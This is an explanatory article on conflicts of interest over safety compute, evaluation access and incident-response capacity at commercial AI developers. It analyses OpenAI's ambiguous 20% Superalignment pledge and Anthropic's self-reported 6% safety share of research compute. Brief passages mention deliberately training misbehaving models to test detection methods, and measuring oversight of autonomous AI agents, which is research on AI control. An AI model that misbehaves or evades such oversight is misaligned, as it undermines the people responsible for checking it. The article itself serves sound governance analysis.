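# Conflicts of interest over safety resources at commercial AI developers

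## What the conflict is and which resources it affects

A small number of companies build and sell the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also employ people to find out whether those systems could do serious harm and to prevent it. This work requires specialised chips, early copies of new models, time in the release schedule and engineers who are free to respond when something goes wrong, all of which the rest of the company also wants. The executives who decide how much of these resources safety work gets are usually also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Professional ethicists call this arrangement a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone has acted improperly.

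### Conflict, misconduct and disagreement

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. *Conflict of Interest*, a study of the problem in courts, companies and medicine, quotes a shorter definition from the philosopher Michael Davis, by which a person has a conflict when something he stands to gain or lose tends to interfere with the judgment he owes to somebody else.

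Both definitions describe a situation rather than an act. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on American medicine that draws on Thompson's work, holds that a conflict exists whether or not the money influences anyone. The secondary interest is normally respectable (doctors have to earn a living) and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary one in a decision. Once it does distort a decision, the chapter treats the matter as a different kind of offence, such as malpractice or scientific misconduct, which calls for different procedures. Lawyers take a similar view. *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* (Davis and Johnston, 2009) explains that every lawyer runs into conflicts from time to time, and that lawyers are censured for taking the client without dealing with the conflict.

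For an AI developer, the primary interest is the safety of the people its models may affect, and the secondary interest is revenue, market share or share price. The analogy with medicine is imperfect because physicians agree to put patients first when they enter the profession, while a company takes on a comparable duty only through its charter, its public promises or the law. A shareholder might fairly argue that the company exists to make a profit. The charge of conflict is therefore strongest against a developer that has promised to put safety first.

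Honest disagreement about risk differs from a conflict of interest, because two people with no money at stake can still disagree about how dangerous a model is. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes a developer that estimates the risks differently from one that has different values, for example because it counts commercial gains that its critics do not. Evidence can change the first developer's mind but may have little effect on the second. The essay also describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares all the beliefs of the safety advocates but hurries because it thinks a competitor a year behind would be worse. In the National Academies' terms, this developer has a conflict of obligation, meaning that it has two duties and neither is clearly secondary.

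The belief "we must stay ahead" is also the profitable one, and an outsider cannot tell whether the belief or the profit drove a decision. The committee thought that reviewers could almost never establish motives reliably, so it judged circumstances instead of people. It asked how large the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, how much discretion the decision-maker has, how much is at stake, how many people the consequences reach, and to whom the decision-maker has to answer. A frontier AI developer does badly on most of these questions. The Axios reporter Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Each company decides for itself, mostly in private, what its safety teams receive.

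### The three resources

Safety researchers need compute, the capacity of the chips that train and run AI models, to experiment on large models. Companies also use these chips for inference, which means running a trained model for customers or their own staff, and for capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. A company's leadership divides the compute among all three uses, and outsiders learn about the split only from what the company chooses to announce, such as OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety or the safety share that Anthropic has measured and published.

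Evaluation access covers which versions of a model a safety tester can use, for how long, with how much compute and information, and with what freedom to publish. The developer holds the model, so it sets these terms for both its own employees and outside testers. Giving testers more access can delay the launch or expose commercial secrets. A tester who receives the finished model two days before release may well find a problem, but by then a delay is very expensive.

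Incident-response capacity consists of the staff, monitoring, spare compute and authority that a company needs to detect, stop, investigate and report a harmful event. Most of this capacity looks wasteful in months without incidents. Security and engineering managers typically run it day to day, but more senior people who are responsible for revenue tend to hold the authority to switch off a paid service or halt a large training run.

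Diversion means using a resource for commercial ends when safety work needs it or was promised it. A company can divert resources by refusing or delaying requests for them, or by moving chips and people to another project. It can also relabel commercially useful work as safety work. For example, stopping a chatbot from ignoring its instructions is both a safety measure and a product improvement. A company that counts all such work as safety can report a large total without giving anything up.

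### Why diversion is likely

Safety work at commercial AI developers uses chips, engineers and time that could also go to commercial work. The same chip can run a safety experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, without being altered or leaving a trace that an outsider could find. Developers can reassign engineers almost as easily, and cutting a week of testing lets the developer start selling a week earlier. Each reassignment is small and, in theory, reversible.

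A company can also measure its revenue every day, but it can't count the disasters that did not happen. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analyse what happens when one person has both tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The Nobel Prize's popular summary, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), gives an example closer to the situation of AI developers, in which a manager whose bonus depends on short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health.

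The model works as follows. An employer hires a worker who divides his attention between a measured task, in the amount m, and an unmeasured task, in the amount u. His pay is

wage = αx + β,

where x is an imperfect measurement of his work on the measured task, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed salary. The personal cost of the work to him depends only on the total, m + u, and up to a certain total he works willingly without any bonus. If α is zero, he puts in that total and is content to split it however the employer asks. If α is above zero, an hour on the measured task earns him something and an hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing, while both tire him equally. So he puts every hour into the measured task. Now suppose that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a home-remodelling contractor, whose punctuality a customer can measure and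 whose attention to detail the customer cannot. The best contract then pays a flat wage with no bonus at all, and this holds even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

That result is stark because the two tasks compete completely for the same attention. In a looser version, where the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate has the same sign as

B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu).

B_m and B_u are what slightly more measured work and slightly more unmeasured work are worth to the employer. C_uu is the rate at which unmeasured work becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C_mu is the rate at which unmeasured work becomes more burdensome as he does more measured work. When the tasks compete, C_mu is positive and the employer should cut the bonus for measured work. When doing one task makes the other easier, C_mu is negative and the bonus leads the worker to do more unmeasured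 work too. Much of the argument about AI developers is over whether C_mu is positive or negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about teachers, contractors and sales forces, so applying their model here requires interpretation. The worker becomes the executive, and the employer becomes a board or the public on whose behalf the executive is supposed to be careful. On that reading, the bonus rate is enormous. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, spending that the leading developers will have to turn into profit by outpacing their competitors. A developer's board cannot remove this incentive the way a school board can flatten teachers' pay, because it cannot stop the stock market from rewarding growth.

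Much of the harm from a serious AI incident would fall on people outside the company. The invented numerical example below shows how much that alone can distort a decision.

A developer keeps 100 chips idle as a reserve for emergencies. A manager can lend them to customers for a week at $2 per chip per hour, which earns 100 × 168 × $2 = $33,600. During that week there is a 1% chance of an incident that the reserve would have prevented. The incident would cost $10 million in total, and the firm would bear $1 million of that.

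| | The firm alone | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the loan | $33,600 | $33,600 |
| Expected cost of an incident | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Net result | +$23,600 | −$66,400 |

The firm therefore lends, and would do so at any probability of an incident below 3.36%, whereas a decision-maker who bore the whole cost would lend only below 0.336%. Between those two figures, the loan is profitable for the firm on average but a net loss for the world. The manager can make this choice without any bad motive and while agreeing with the safety team about every number. A second manager, at a firm that would bear the full $10 million, might sincerely put the chance of an incident at 0.2% and also lend. That loan would reflect a disagreement about risk, with no conflict of interest, but would look identical from outside. Experience would not quickly correct the first manager either, because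 in 99 weeks out of 100 the accounts show $33,600 of income and no loss.

Some of the optimists Mills reports on say legal liability would correct the problem. In the example, it would work if courts made the firm pay for more than $3.36 million of the damage. For that to happen, victims must be able to trace the harm to the missing reserve, and the firm must be able to pay.

### The case for keeping both mandates together

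A mandate is what a person or body must achieve and answer for. There are serious reasons to think that at least some commercial developers should hold the safety mandate despite these conflicts of interest.

Safety staff need to work inside AI companies. According to Redwood Research, people at these companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions, and a researcher who knows the company's systems is less likely to make them. Valued employees can also bargain, if necessary by threatening to quit, and can use their influence on the changes that improve safety most for the least burden on the company. They can also see whether the company keeps its word. Outside pressure works less well because it gives the company a reason to satisfy a regulator or assessor, whose idea of safety may be mistaken, and some of the effort goes into looking safe. The National Academies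 committee makes a similar concession in medicine. It would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design its first clinical trial, because safe use of the product may depend on what that scientist knows.

Commercial AI developers need money from customers and investors to do safety research on the most advanced models, because the research requires access to those models and they are extremely expensive to build. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's spending at $2.8 billion more than its income in a single year. Redwood Research adds that a reasonable developer that gains less and less from further capability will spend more on safety as it grows stronger, although Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances leak to competitors. Refusing commercial money has drawbacks in other fields too. The Institute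 of Medicine's chapter *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) reports that the American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42% of its 2006–2007 budget to come from the drug industry. Doing without industry money would have meant raising annual dues by about $600, to roughly $1,000, or cutting services to members.

Customers may also prefer safe products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, so commercial success follows from the aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's summary of his remarks. In the multitask model, this amounts to claiming that C_mu is negative. He is probably right about a wide range of faults. A bank, for example, has good reason to avoid an assistant that ignores instructions. But he was describing his own company, in remarks reported as it prepared to sell shares,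 and his argument covers only the harms that buyers notice. In the invented example, the customers who rent the reserve chips get exactly what they pay for. The argument is therefore strongest for everyday reliability and weakest for spare capacity kept for rare disasters, which mostly hurt people who aren't customers.

### Four remedies

According to the National Academies, conflict-of-interest policies in medicine mostly work by requiring disclosure of financial ties, prohibiting some of them and managing the rest. Four remedies are available for conflicts over safety resources at AI developers.

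Separation of mandates gives safety decisions to people or bodies that are not responsible for commercial results. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports a version of this, in which the employer does best to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and to attach strong rewards only to the first. American medical colleges and universities adopted a similar principle in 2008, that different people should make research decisions and financial decisions. In a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 94% of responding institutions had separated responsibility for research from investment management, but only 61% had separated it from technology transfer, the licensing of discoveries, which is much closer to the research. The Institute wanted the governing body to oversee an institution's own conflicts because the reputation and tenure of chief executives can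 depend on the institution's finances, but this helps only if the governing body's members do not depend on those finances in the same way.

Ring-fencing a resource means reserving it for one purpose under a rule that whoever controls it cannot waive alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that firms use such constraints instead of rewards where performance is hard to assess. A ring-fence around the 100 chips would forbid the loan whatever the manager thought of the odds. It would also cost $33,600 a week in lost income, about $1.75 million a year, even if no incident ever occurred. It would not help if the real shortage were of engineers.

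In outside checking, someone who does not work for the developer's management reviews how the resource is used. Its value depends on the checker's independence. The National Academies committee insisted that reviewers have no conflicts of interest themselves. Mills reports doubts about the independence of AI evaluators, some of whom have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of funders.

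Disclosure, which means publishing what safety work receives, is the cheapest of the four. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a guide from a business-ethics research group, gives this low cost as one reason for its popularity. The guide cites research suggesting that disclosure can make matters worse, because advisers who have declared an interest may feel free to give more biased advice once the client "has been warned". In the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, Thompson and Archon Fung observe that published information may go unnoticed. They also warn against overly strict rules, citing an education economist who was kept away from federal student-loan policy because she still had student debt. At an AI developer, disclosure is attractive because it gives a board or regulator a figure for the unmeasured task to compare with revenue. That figure then becomes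 a target, as test scores do, and the easiest way to raise it is to relabel other work as safety work.

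## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling future AI systems. Ten months later, people familiar with the team OpenAI had set up for this research told Fortune magazine that the team had received far less than that. OpenAI has since maintained that it is keeping the promise. Both claims could be true, because OpenAI never said precisely what total the fifth would be calculated from, or when it was due.

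### The announcement of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade. Current alignment methods rely on people to supervise the AI, and Sutskever and Leike expected those methods to fail once people could no longer judge what it was doing. They gave themselves four years to solve this problem.

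The new Superalignment team's plan depended on compute. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI makes the promise twice in the announcement. It first says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later says the 20% will go "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment. Sutskever and Leike call the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but add that they expect many teams to contribute. They also say the team's work is in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer.

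Journalists immediately disagreed about what the promise meant. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips that had not yet arrived. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as 20% of "today's secured computing power". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), but this did not clarify which compute he meant.

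### Refused requests and the end of the team

The fullest account of what happened next is Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which draws on about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said the team's chips came from a company-wide budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers could request extra "flex" capacity for new projects. According to the sources, senior managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

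The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. Both jobs covered more than safety. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so there is no public explanation of the refusals from the people who reportedly made them.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. The sources described him as the only member of the team with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On the first account, the team may have suffered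 partly because its leader had lost a power struggle, whereas on the second, OpenAI never budgeted for the compute it had announced.

Neither account shows where the chips went instead. Kahn does not trace them to any product, and they may have gone to capability research. There was commercial demand for them, however. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), called compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and wrote that more of it between 2023 and 2025 would have brought in customers and revenue faster. This gave OpenAI a motive to divert the chips to commercial uses, but does not show that it did so.

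Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that Leike posted only "I resigned" on 15 May 2024 and explained why on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered the explanation the same day. In it, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in the preceding months. Sutskever, who left the same week, made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

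Leike's statement is the best evidence, since he made it under his own name and had run the team. But he gave no percentage and did not say that OpenAI had broken a promise. The stronger allegation comes from anonymous sources, who told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Their fear was reasonable, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the clause and that OpenAI had never used it. *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* (Nex AI News, 2024), published three days before Kahn's article, cites one person on the team who gave a similar account of refused requests. That person may also have talked to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

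OpenAI closed the team within days of the resignations and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's count. The company told Bloomberg that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", as quoted in Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said that this change had begun weeks earlier. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models.

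Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a joint post. They said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and they put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theoretical work about later ones. That is a defensible research strategy. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed safety staff, and that all three companies thought the work belonged throughout the business. Critics replied that a dedicated team was the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Closing the team also made the 20% promise harder to check. While the team existed, anyone with access to the compute budget could look up its share. Afterwards, somebody had to decide which work in other departments counted.

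### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman and cited Kahn's article. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the real percentage was if not. Their question left out the words "secured to date", an omission OpenAI could have corrected.

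Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that he had assured the lawmakers OpenAI would keep the promise over multiple years. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured", and he maintained that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. His answer on compute included no schedule and no figure for how much safety work had received.

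According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, Altman posted on X the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving safety "at least 20% of the computing resources". He did not mention 2023 chips, so a reader could reasonably take this to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI owned or rented at the time. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported the minimum as a maximum, "up to 20%".

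Kwon had a point about the team. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, and it did not reserve the whole 20% for Superalignment, although the opening lines give that impression. His argument about the purpose was weaker. Sutskever and Leike had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and had distinguished this from the existing work on ChatGPT. The phrase "safety efforts across the company" covers both, so OpenAI could relabel routine product work on ChatGPT and count it towards the 20%, though whether it does so is unknown.

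### A fixed base and a growing fleet

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Over four years, it might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. The last reading fits the original plan fairly well, although it sounds like an excuse, because the team would have needed most of its compute after it had built the automated researcher.

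An example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its fleet every year. One unit running for a year is a unit-year. The percentages in the table are shares of the whole fleet in each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, for comparison | 100 units | 200 units | 400 units | 800 units | 1,500 unit-years |
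| 5% of the first-year stock each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | about 0.6% | 20 unit-years |
| 1% of the first-year stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | about 2.1% | 20 unit-years |
| 20% of the first-year stock each year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 unit-years |
| 20% of the current fleet each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 unit-years |

Under the most generous interpretation of OpenAI's promise, safety researchers get 15 times as much compute as under the least generous. Under every interpretation that bases the 20% on a first-year figure, safety work ends up with at most 2.5% of OpenAI's total compute, even if the company delivers every chip on time.

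OpenAI's fleet grew faster than in the example. Friar put it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Five per cent of the 2023 fleet is 0.01 gigawatts, which was about 1.7% of the 2024 fleet and 0.5% of the 2025 fleet. The full 20% of the 2023 fleet was about 2.1% of the 2025 fleet. These shares are approximate because gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more calculations for the same power. The base could also have been larger than 0.2 gigawatts, because the compute "secured to date" in July 2023 may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but did not yet have. Friar explains that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance.

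The choice of base also changes what the promise costs. Friar's figures put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. At that rate, giving up 5% of the 2023 fleet corresponds to about $100 million of revenue a year, and giving up 20% of the 2025 fleet to about $4 billion. The true cost could be quite different, because many of the chips were used for research and earned nothing directly. Still, an executive might readily approve the smaller sum but fight hard over the larger one.

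The most specific figure to emerge since, 1–2% of compute for the Superalignment team, is ambiguous in the same way. It appears in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of Farrow and Marantz's 16,000-word New Yorker investigation of Altman. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the investigation in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The summary does not give the base or the evidence behind the figure, so it deserves less confidence than Kahn's reporting.

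If the figure is right and refers to the 2024 fleet, the team received about what it was due under the 5%-a-year reading. If it refers to the July 2023 stock, the team received less than half of that, though OpenAI could still say that most of the compute was due later. Either way, the team received far less than 20% of the 2023 stock each year. On Kwon's reading, one team's share cannot show whether the company as a whole kept its promise.

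### What the pledge lacked

OpenAI could have defined the total compute from which the 20% would be calculated in one sentence, for example as the chips running on 5 July 2023 plus those under contract. Without a definition, even an honest employee with full access to the accounts could not have worked out how much compute was due. Any proposal to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety by law would also need to define the total.

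OpenAI also set no schedule for providing the compute. The four years run until July 2027, so the company can still claim that most of it is to come. A minimum for each quarter would have fitted the company's budget cycle and exposed a shortfall by the autumn of 2023.

OpenAI also did not give responsibility for the promise to anyone who controlled the chips. Sutskever and Leike had to ask other executives for compute, and after they left, neither Kwon in his answer nor Altman in his post named anyone responsible for the 20%. Kwon did mention a new safety and security committee, which was then reviewing OpenAI's processes.

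OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the compute it has supplied. The company has released commercially sensitive figures before, though secrecy might still explain the omission. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement OpenAI issued after it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, explains its decision to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "despite its competitive sensitivity". The statement contains no figure for safety compute.

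Finally, the announcement set no consequence for failing to keep the promise. Nor did the promise reserve the compute, because according to the sources, the executives who controlled the budget could set the promise aside by declining a request. The senators' letter did not compel OpenAI to give a percentage, and Kwon did not give one.

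## Anthropic's published figures on safety compute

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one July week went to safety work. No other large developer seems to have released a figure as specific. OpenAI promised its safety researchers a percentage of its compute but has not said how much they received. Anthropic's figure is self-reported, is a share of research compute only, and depends on which work the company called safety.

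### One week in July

Anthropic published the figure on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Five days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic argued that the public needed more information to judge such a slowdown, and it offered three measurements from its own operations. They cover how much of its AI research Claude performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and how it allocates compute.

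*אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes the compute measurement as a snapshot of 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of work that Anthropic counted as safety. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, according to Reuters reporter Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

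None of these three reports identifies who sorted the work into categories, but Anthropic did use Claude to measure automation. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate how far AI had taken over. Anthropic has about 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, so sorting compute by hand would be slow, and it seems likely that some of that sorting was automated too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

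A single week is a small sample, because a developer's compute use changes a lot when a large training run starts or ends. Suppose research uses 100 units of compute in a week, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to one training run. If the run finishes and the company gives those 40 units to customers, the safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety researchers have received no more compute. Anthropic also published the figure two months after the week it describes, so it could have picked a flattering week, although there is no evidence that it did. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, which would largely remove this problem.

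### What the 12% means

Anthropic also published a figure of about 12%, which journalists have reported in incompatible ways. Soni, Infobae, Globes and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used by AI-driven research, meaning research carried out by Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), published more than five weeks after the post, describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which is not a measure of safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, written for Bloomberg, combines the two figures, reporting that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

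The first reading is very probably right. Four outlets read the same post that way within a day or so, and Ghaffary's range fits it, since she also says the safety share varies with the type of research. Her wording is misleading in other ways. Monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and readers who see "computing resources" will assume the total includes the chips that serve customers.

The two figures together also limit how much of the research compute Claude could have been using. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that went to AI-driven research, and let *r* be the safety share, in per cent, of the remaining research compute. If AI-driven research is part of the total behind the 6%, then

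6 = 12*a* + *r*(1 − *a*).

Since *r* cannot be negative, *a* cannot exceed one half, allowing for rounding. If AI-driven research took a quarter of the compute, 4% of the rest went to safety. If it took half, none of the rest went to safety. That is hard to believe, so *a* was probably well below half.

The 12% safety share of AI-driven research may mean that Anthropic steers its agents towards safety, or that safety researchers rely on agents more than their colleagues do. It could also result from how Anthropic classified its largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and consist almost entirely of capability work. If Anthropic classed those runs as human-directed, the AI-driven category would exclude the biggest capability projects, making its safety share look high.

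### From research compute to all compute

Neither percentage includes the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers. Estimating safety's share of the company's total compute therefore requires knowing how much of that total goes to research, and the best public evidence comes from the company's accounts. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the securities regulator, as American companies must before selling shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's description of the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, and it told investors that demand for compute had historically exceeded its supply.

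Anthropic can move chips in the fungible pool to wherever they earn most. That flexibility is reassuring for an investor but a risk for a safety researcher, and the shortage increases the risk because there is always another use waiting. Gan's list of the four uses has no separate entry for safety, which presumably falls under research. The pool is also less flexible than the word "fungible" implies. According to Gan, the same filing warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

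Gan also reports that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. If that lab is Anthropic, and if all of the 73% paid for AI research, then 6% of it would be

0.73 × 6% ≈ 4.4%

of all compute. The result changes with the fraction that really went to research:

| Research as a share of all compute | Safety research as a share of all compute |
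|---|---|
| 100% (the upper limit) | 6% |
| 73% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 3% |

The 4.4% is only an illustration. Gan does not name the lab when he gives the 73%, and the guess that it is Anthropic is based on his use of Anthropic's filing elsewhere in the paper. Compute not used by paying customers could also include use by free users of Claude and by staff doing work other than research, which would lower the research share, although the words "at least" allow for a higher figure. The 73% is also a share of money in a set of accounts, while the 6% is a share of compute in one week. A developer that runs its research on older, cheaper chips would get different results from the two methods.

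Even so, the calculation is useful for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic may be giving safety a larger share of its total compute than OpenAI would have given in 2025 by keeping its promise in full. OpenAI promised 20%, compared with Anthropic's 6%, but it tied that promise to its 2023 compute, and a fifth of its 2023 fleet was only about 2.1% of its 2025 fleet. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's promise covered only research on controlling superintelligence, while Anthropic's 6% covers several kinds of safety work.

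Small changes in the percentage also involve a great deal of money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints about the company by a critic, Nathan Calvin. The list includes deals for $500 billion of compute, one per cent of which is $5 billion.

### Sorting safety from capability

Much of the work at an AI developer serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a test of whether a model can find security flaws in software is useful to the safety team and to a product team that hopes to sell the model to security firms. Outsiders cannot classify such work by monitoring the hardware. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

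Anthropic's rule for mixed work could have a large effect. In the invented example below, a developer uses 100 units of research compute: 6 mainly for safety, 84 mainly for capability and 10 equally for both.

| Treatment of the 10 mixed units | Reported safety share |
|---|---|
| All count as capability (Anthropic's rule) | 6% |
| Half count as safety | 11% |
| All count as safety | 16% |

Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing the first row, since the last would have given a more impressive number. The rule removes one of the easiest ways to relabel commercial work as safety work. But it applies only where the two purposes are equal, and somebody has to judge when they are. A project that is 55% safety and 45% capability presumably counts as safety in full. The 6% could therefore be too low if there is a lot of evenly mixed work, as Anthropic's word "conservative" implies, but it could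 also be too high if much of the safety work also improves the product.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses the same problem for a different reason. Westover and Sheffield want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use for capability, so they need a definition that companies cannot evade by redescribing their work. They note that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability, but they reject it, mainly because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute on safety. Their own definition is narrower, but it still errs toward counting harmless work as capability to avoid missing real capability work, much as Anthropic's rule does.

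Westover and Sheffield's definition would be less suitable for measuring safety effort. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which makes sense when the aim is to slow down large training runs. A loose rule might misclassify many small projects without affecting the pace of AI, but a good deal of safety research needs little compute and could be among the work misclassified.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count routine protection as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what a fuller disclosure could include. In the example, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research (including safety), 19% for customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers (models that screen for misuse), while 7% sits idle. The other research is about 6% of all research compute, which is close to Anthropic's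 figure. This doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure, because the example is not a measurement and may be based on that figure.

Adding the classifiers would double the apparent safety total from 4% to 8% of all compute. They could be included because they prevent real harm. They could also be treated as a cost of sale, like the guards in a jewellery shop, because a developer may be unable to sell a powerful model without them. Their compute would tend to grow with the number of customers, so a developer that included them could report rising safety compute as sales boomed, while its safety researchers had the same number of chips as before.

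### What the share leaves out

If Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same rules, the figures will show whether safety's share is rising or falling. Readers will also need the absolute amount of compute to interpret the percentage. For example, if research compute triples and the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, safety researchers have twice as much compute as before. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the risks have grown faster.

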